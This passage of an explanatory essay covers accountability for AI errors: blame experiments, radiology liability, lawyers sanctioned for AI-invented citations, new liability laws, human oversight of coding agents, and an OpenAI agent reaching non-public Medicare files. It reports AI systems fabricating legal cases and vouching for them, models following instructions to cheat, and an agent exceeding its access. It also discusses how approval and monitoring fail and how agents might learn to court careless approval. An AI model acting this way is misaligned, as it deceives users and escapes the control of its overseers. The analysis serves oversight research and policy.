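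The case is only a partial example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez could have looked up and so had more control than the term implies. It does fit the term in that Vasquez answered to a court that could have sent her to prison, while the people who had removed her colleague and decided against an earlier warning answered mainly to an agency that makes recommendations.

### How observers divide the blame

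The prosecutors' choice resembles how ordinary people assign blame when they read about such crashes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal crashes to participants and asked them to allocate the blame. In each story, a main driver controlled the car and a backup driver could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was acting correctly and the backup wrongly took over. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, as in Tempe.

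When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded that if courts react the same way, they will tend to absolve carmakers, and governments may need to regulate the safety of these cars directly.

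The participants read short invented stories, whereas a real jury would hear evidence about the car's design and receive instructions from a judge. Still, the finding matters for cooperative systems in general, because many of their accidents happen only when the program gives a wrong answer and the person misses it. If observers discount the program's mistake whenever the person also makes one, adding a person to a system partly protects its maker.

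### A record that the program was right

In medicine the roles can be reversed, when a program finds the problem and a doctor rejects its finding. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient had sued. Some were told that the radiologist had used no AI, some that an AI program had also missed the abnormality, and some that the program had found it. Two further groups were also told how often such a program was wrong. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

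| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use it | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and how often it misses them | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, and how often its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

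The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row, and only the record of the program's output changes. The share siding with the patient was almost 17 points higher than with no AI when the record showed that the program had found the bleed. It was about six points lower than with no AI when the record showed that the program had missed the bleed too, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI.

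In the bleed case, information about false alerts removed all of this disadvantage. That is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses an alert from a program that is often wrong has not necessarily been careless. In the cancer case, the same information made a much smaller difference, which may have been due to chance. A hospital that measures its program's error rate is therefore also collecting evidence that may help its doctors in court.

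*Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article on stress in the profession, reports that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. Radiologists may routinely dismiss these findings. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes a survey of 65 radiologists who used a program to look for brain bleeds. Only two agreed that they trusted the program when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 considered its false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable.

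The stored alerts give a misleading picture of a doctor's judgement because lawyers see them only after something has gone wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program flags 100 scans, ten of which show a bleed. A radiologist accepts nine of the ten true alerts and correctly dismisses 85 of the 90 false ones. A jury will hear about the one bleed she missed and probably nothing about the 85 correct dismissals. She could protect herself by ordering further tests after every alert, which would find the missed bleed but give 85 more patients tests they did not need.

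Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, made the same complaint about incentives in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The article describes a follow-up experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that a program had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the alert, nearly 75 per cent of participants decided that she had failed in her duty of care. When she had read it once before the alert and again after it, 53 per cent did. (Penn State describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the single reader, but these figures imply about 40 per cent.)

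Reading the scan first should also help the radiologist explain herself, as a critiquing system would, and Buçinca's experiments suggest that it may reduce errors. But it takes longer, and hospitals often buy these programs to save reading time. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, says nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the program has missed the abnormality too.

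An earlier experiment had a similar result for treatment decisions. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that researchers showed 2,000 American adults one of four cases in which a program recommended either standard or unusual care and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. When the program recommended standard care, participants were more lenient toward doctors who accepted the advice than toward those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

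All these participants read about a page of text, whereas jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages are poor predictions of verdicts. The differences between conditions are better evidence. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and lawyers negotiating a settlement may take those differences into account. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system's result causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

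### How responsible the user feels

Users also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, it always left a correct action available. In the tenth, the researchers arranged for every action to end in a crash.

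Participants with only one permitted action made better decisions than everyone else in the first nine emergencies and felt less responsible for the final crash. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another in either respect. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the user's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

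These participants were more accurate than the others because they left the decision to the program. In the first nine emergencies, always clicking on the only permitted action would have given a perfect score, and the few who rejected the program's choice would have done better to accept it. The researchers ask whether an organisation should require human oversight at all if performance improves only once the overseer has no real choice.

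No available action could have prevented the final crash. Participants with six options still felt more responsible for it than those with only one. A company could exploit this by leaving a second button on the screen so that operators would blame themselves for accidents they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and think they should not satisfy the AI Act's oversight requirements.

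Participants did not shift the blame to the developer when they had only one option. The paper's abstract says that judgements of the AI system's responsibility did not change either, but its results report a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

Nobody gained from a crash in Faas's experiment, but Nils Köbis and colleagues studied people who could gain from a machine's misconduct. In the main task of their 13 experiments, published in *Nature* in 2025, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

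About 95 per cent of participants who reported die rolls themselves were honest. Honesty fell when people delegated the reporting to a machine, most of all when they could set a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Only 12 to 16 per cent of those participants chose full honesty. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without telling it themselves or specifying how the machine should lie. Participants who had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll, cheated less than those who set a goal.

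The researchers also gave written instructions to language models and to people acting as agents. Both usually followed honest instructions, but the models were much more willing to follow instructions to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. An employer who replaces a human assistant with a program may therefore lose a safeguard, the assistant's refusal to falsify a report, and notice it only afterward.

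Feeling responsible is different from being accountable. People can feel responsible when nobody has asked them to explain anything, as Faas's participants did, and a court can hold people to account regardless of how they feel. The feeling still matters because it may affect how carefully people work, as it seemed to with Skitka's students. But a hospital survey showing that doctors feel responsible does not establish that any patient could get an explanation from them. The die-rollers were not accountable in any serious sense because nobody could question an individual about a roll, so the experiments do not show how they would have behaved if someone could.

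### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases invented by AI, even though their accountability is about as clear as it can be. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, and a judge can question and punish her. The citations are also easy to check, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in New York. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited six decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied yes. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the cases. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

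Newspapers around the world covered the case, so later offenders could have known the risk. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by that November. Many involve people representing themselves, whom judges often only warn. The table lists some penalties for lawyers in the United States.

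| Case | What happened | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, February 2025 | One lawyer used his firm's own AI tool, and two others signed without checking | Fines of $3,000, $1,000 and $1,000; the first lawyer removed from the case |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, May 2025 | One firm's AI-assisted outline went into a brief that another firm also submitted | The firms paid about $31,000 |
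| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | A lawyer added unchecked citations from ChatGPT to two motions | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar; no fine |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, September 2025 | 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were false | $10,000 fine |

Fines are typically between $1,000 and $10,000, which is not much for a law firm. The Alabama judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* refused to impose one, reasoning that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment worked. She instead imposed penalties that affect a lawyer's career.

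The count could have grown even if sanctions had made each user more careful, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023 and courts have learned to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations because they had read about Schwartz. Still, the cases show that clear accountability does not reliably prevent errors. The lawyer in *Noland* said that he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and not read the result before filing it. He knew that he would have to answer for the brief, but he does not seem to have suspected that it contained errors.

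Detection can fail too. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers had not reported the false quotations, and the court declined to award them their costs partly for that reason. Lawyers have a strong incentive to find mistakes in their opponents' briefs, but few other users of AI have opponents checking their work, so similar errors in medical notes or benefit decisions probably go undetected more often.

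In these cases, judges established what had happened within months, the lawyers had to explain themselves in public, and the penalties went to people who could easily have prevented the error. The judges also had little trouble resolving the problem of many hands. They punished lawyers who had signed without reading, or made the firms pay. No court ever gave Herzberg's family a comparable account of Uber's decisions.

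### New rules on liability

Legislators have begun to remove some of the arguments companies use to avoid paying for harm. In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive to replace the one from 1985, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

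Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried something similar in a Canadian tribunal after its website chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer about discounted fares. As the tribunal understood it, the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

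The two laws deal differently with the arguments a defendant is likely to make.

| Defendant's argument | EU directive | California's AB 316 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI acted on its own | A maker stays liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour | Not allowed as a defence |
| Some errors are inevitable | The injured person need not prove carelessness, but must prove a defect | Still open to the defendant |
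| The doctor approved the result | Does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient | The defendant can still argue that others were at fault |
| The licence excludes liability | Has no effect against the injured person | Not addressed |

AB 316 bars developers, and hospitals and employers that use AI, from what Nissenbaum described as blaming the computer. But it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. A developer could therefore bring back Matthias's argument in another form, by claiming that nobody could have predicted what the program would do rather than that the program acted by itself.

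The directive goes further against that argument, though a maker can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. For cooperative systems, the directive's most important rule is probably the one about other people's mistakes. If a defective program misses a bleed and a radiologist agrees with it, the maker cannot reduce the patient's compensation on the grounds that the radiologist should have noticed. National law may let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

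The directive lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a refused loan, an unfair rejection by an employer or a breach of privacy. The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who must prove that someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Whether a doctor was negligent remains a matter for each country's law.

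### What an injured person can find out

A right to compensation is of little use to a patient who cannot prove that the program was defective. Under the directive, she first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a scan that shows a bleed and a report that does not mention it. A court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the score the program gave her scan, the alert threshold and earlier test results. The court has to protect trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

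If the maker refuses to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If it complies but the technical material is still excessively difficult to use as proof, the patient need only show that a defect or the causal link was likely for the court to presume it. The maker can try to rebut either presumption. These rules largely answer the kind of trade-secret argument SCHUFA made, at least for injuries the directive covers.

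AB 316 gives Californians no new right to evidence, though American courts already let the parties to a lawsuit demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. Sampson's widow used that process to learn that nobody had read the ultrasound film. But the process is expensive, and a settlement can end it before the important witnesses testify, as happened with the Therac-25.

Neither approach can produce records that nobody kept. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov point out that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model was running, which documents it retrieved or what thresholds applied. The supplier may have changed several of these by the time anyone complains, and different firms may hold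 the remaining evidence.

Deadlines make this worse. A person injured by a defective product generally has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs, which does not apply yet, is only six months. A hospital could therefore follow the rules and still delete the record of a missed bleed long before the patient's time to sue runs out.

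## 2025 to 2026: people approving the actions of AI agents

A radiologist who uses a detection program accepts or rejects one finding, and nothing happens to the patient until she acts. An AI agent, by contrast, is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, to pursue a goal. If a person made every decision in the series, she would be doing most of the work herself, so she instead sets limits on what the agent may do, approves some of its actions, or checks the result.

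Software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 12 for users who seemed expert in the task and five for novices, so the people best able to judge the agent's work let it do more between instructions. These numbers are approximate because a language model classified the decisions in the sessions.

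### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why discount codes expire an hour early and to fix the problem. She can find out what is happening, and stop it, at several points:

1. Before the agent starts, she chooses which files it can open and which commands it can run without asking. She knows what it could reach but not what it will do. She can rule out some kinds of damage entirely, for example by withholding the password to the live database.
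2. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan, which she can reject before anything has changed.
3. It requests permission to run a script that prepares a test database. She can refuse, but she sees only the script's name unless she opens the file.
4. As the agent works, its actions scroll up her screen. She can interrupt if she is watching and understands an action before it finishes.
5. The agent asks whether codes should expire at midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's. She can correct it, but the question tells her nothing about problems the agent has not detected.
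6. It presents three changed lines of code and a set of passed tests. She can reject the code, but this does not undo anything the agent did while writing it.
7. A colleague reviews the change before it goes live, and the shop can withdraw it later.

If the script in step 3 also emptied a table that another team was using, the three lines of code would not show it, so both reviewers could do their jobs perfectly and still miss the damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Developers have long practice in reviewing finished code, but in this case the review would happen after the table had been emptied.

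### What people approve

Anthropic has published most of the figures on how people supervise agents, using its own records of Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Wu, Wermke and colleagues report an independent survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

| What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
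| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% | Anthropic, from usage records |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | Anthropic, from usage records |
| Sessions in which users let every action through automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% by their 750th session | Anthropic, from usage records |
| Turns (the agent's work after one instruction) that users interrupted | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic, from usage records |
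| Careful code reviewers who often approved some type of action without close review | 61% | Wu and colleagues, from developers' own reports |

The 97 per cent is close to the 93 per cent reported in an earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent of them. The 39 per cent does not prove that users examine plans more carefully for danger, since they may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

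Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, for what they knew was a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own data at risk.

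The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that the problem also affects careful people working on their own projects. The 61 per cent in the table are developers who said they closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more requests to approve. The researchers recruited volunteers, kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless and suspicious ones, and relied on self-reports, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

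Experienced users of Claude Code approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise is also hard to interpret because a longer turn gives the user more to interrupt.

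People most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers in the independent survey similarly said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose a poor approach or changed more than they had requested. These interruptions improve the work but do not necessarily catch anything dangerous, and neither source measures how many harmful actions they prevent.

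### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents makes this kind of inattention likely. Their argument, in a position paper from August 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot test an agent against every situation in advance, and some errors do not appear in its finished output. Somebody therefore has to supervise it while it works.
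2. Doing this well takes sustained attention, an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying task.
3. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. She faces a stream of requests and more text than she can read, so she starts approving by habit.
4. As the agent takes over more of the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes.
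5. If the developer then treats her approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

The paper summarises this as "Oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators and adds the feedback loop in the last step. Automation bias and the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment also support the third step.

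The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write essays or answer questions, and they may hand over the task without supervising the AI. Studies of endoscopists, who did supervise a program closely, had mixed results on whether their skill declined. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a working agent. Whether it exists probably depends on how companies use approval data. A developer that checked whether approved actions led to harm would be less likely to reward an agent for getting careless approvals.

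Their remedies involve both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and group related actions so that users can judge them together. They could also limit what an agent may do without permission, which would save the user's attention for decisions that need it. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task unaided, and stop rewarding them for the volume of work they approve.

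The paper also recommends planting known errors to check whether the overseer catches them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. If the overseer misses one, the employer could offer a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results in performance reviews. Following their advice to separate the person who oversees an agent from anyone who benefits from its output is also expensive. The developer at the online shop works alone with her agent, so her employer would need to pay someone else to watch it.

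The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions she must authorise, often faster than she can follow. The distinction is fair, but the Claude Code data suggest that users do adapt, by changing when they step in. Researchers do not yet know whether this protects users as well as careful approval would.

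### The case for fewer checks

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says oversight should depend on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In this mode, a second program checks the agent's actions and blocks those that appear destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. The session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

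In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. An ordinary user would benefit very little from the extra requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user as attentive as these testers would have to read about 7,400 requests for each dangerous one she stopped.

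Anthropic sells the product, and users who spend less time approving actions can get more work out of it, so independent replication would be valuable. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose which mode to use, a model graded the harm, and the figures do not show how many sessions of each kind were not flagged.

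Anthropic calls the automatic check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully examines every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This narrows its disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues, who also want to reserve people's attention for important decisions. They differ more over what happens to the person between those decisions, because someone who has watched nothing for an hour may not understand the one request that reaches her.

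Developers seem to want several kinds of checks. Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. Reversibility helps because a person can then judge the result instead of predicting it. If the online shop's database could restore yesterday's table in a minute, the developer would hardly need to approve the script.

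Automatic checking also changes what the user can answer for. A developer who approved a destructive command can say what she saw and why she agreed. If the automatic check allowed the command, she can explain only why she used that mode, and she may never have chosen it if it was the default. The company that built the check and set the default is then better able to explain the failure.

### The Medicare portal

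In June 2026 an AI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agent internally on a research task about public spending on medicine, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

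Documents released to the Australian parliament in November show when people found out about the breach. The table follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and uses Australian dates, so the breach appears under 19 June (18 June in the United States).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent opened the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
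| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency running Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, received a briefing |
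| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it |

For up to 54 days of the delay, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It discovered the breach during a review of past runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. For at least the next 29 days, its security team knew about the breach but the Australian government did not.

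OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to explain this to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He opened with an apology and said the company's response was "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

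Committee members asked why the company had not contacted ministers directly. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that OpenAI staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. This had let it alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

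In Bovens's terms, the committee was a forum and OpenAI was the actor. The company explained its conduct and answered questions, and the committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". The legal consequences have been slight. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

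The government accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, and expects to introduce national AI standards to parliament in 2027. One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. As described, the offence would depend on the company's precautions, so arguing that nobody intended the harm would help the company little. Parliament has not yet passed any of these measures.

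The government also had to explain its own conduct. News of the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In a text message on 18 September, Services Australia's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Officials may have had good reasons to repair the portal before telling the public, but a government that is both the victim and one of the forums has an interest in when the public finds out. The messages became public after a request by Senator Fatima Payman.

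### Approval, monitoring and ownership

In the opinion article *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that calling an agent autonomous hides the human decisions behind it. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, someone gave it permission to do so and someone authorised its use. They also say that no single person controls all of these decisions. An organisation can partly make up for this by naming an owner for the whole workflow, who answers for the agent's purpose, permissions and supervision. The table compares this with the other two arrangements.

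| Arrangement | What the person can know | What she can control | What she may have to answer for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | The text of a request, but often not its full effects | Whether that action happens | Every approval, including those she could not judge |
| Monitoring | The sequence of actions, if she is watching or an alarm alerts her | Whether the agent continues, though some damage may already be done | Missing or ignoring a warning |
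| Owning the workflow | The agent's purpose, permissions and past failures, but not every action | What the agent can reach, who checks it and whether it runs at all | The design of the whole arrangement and the response when it fails |

Approval is the only one of the three that requires a person to decide before each action, so it suits a few serious and irreversible actions, such as deleting customer records. Its weakness is that it records the person's consent whether or not she understood the request. After an accident, that record could make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over.

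OpenAI could not have relied on human approval to prevent the Medicare breach, since its later review covered billions of runs. Monitoring would have been more practical. Albanese said the site had refused some of the agent's requests before the breach, and an alarm could have alerted someone to those refusals. Searching the records afterwards is slow and costly. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review its agents' past behaviour.

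Better monitoring might have removed most of the first 54 days, but it would not have shortened the next 29, when the security team already knew. A named owner could have shortened that delay if she had the duty to inform the Australian government and the authority to do it before the investigation was complete. The owner would also have needed the power to keep the agent off the internet until the alarm worked, because without it OpenAI would only have chosen in advance whom to blame.
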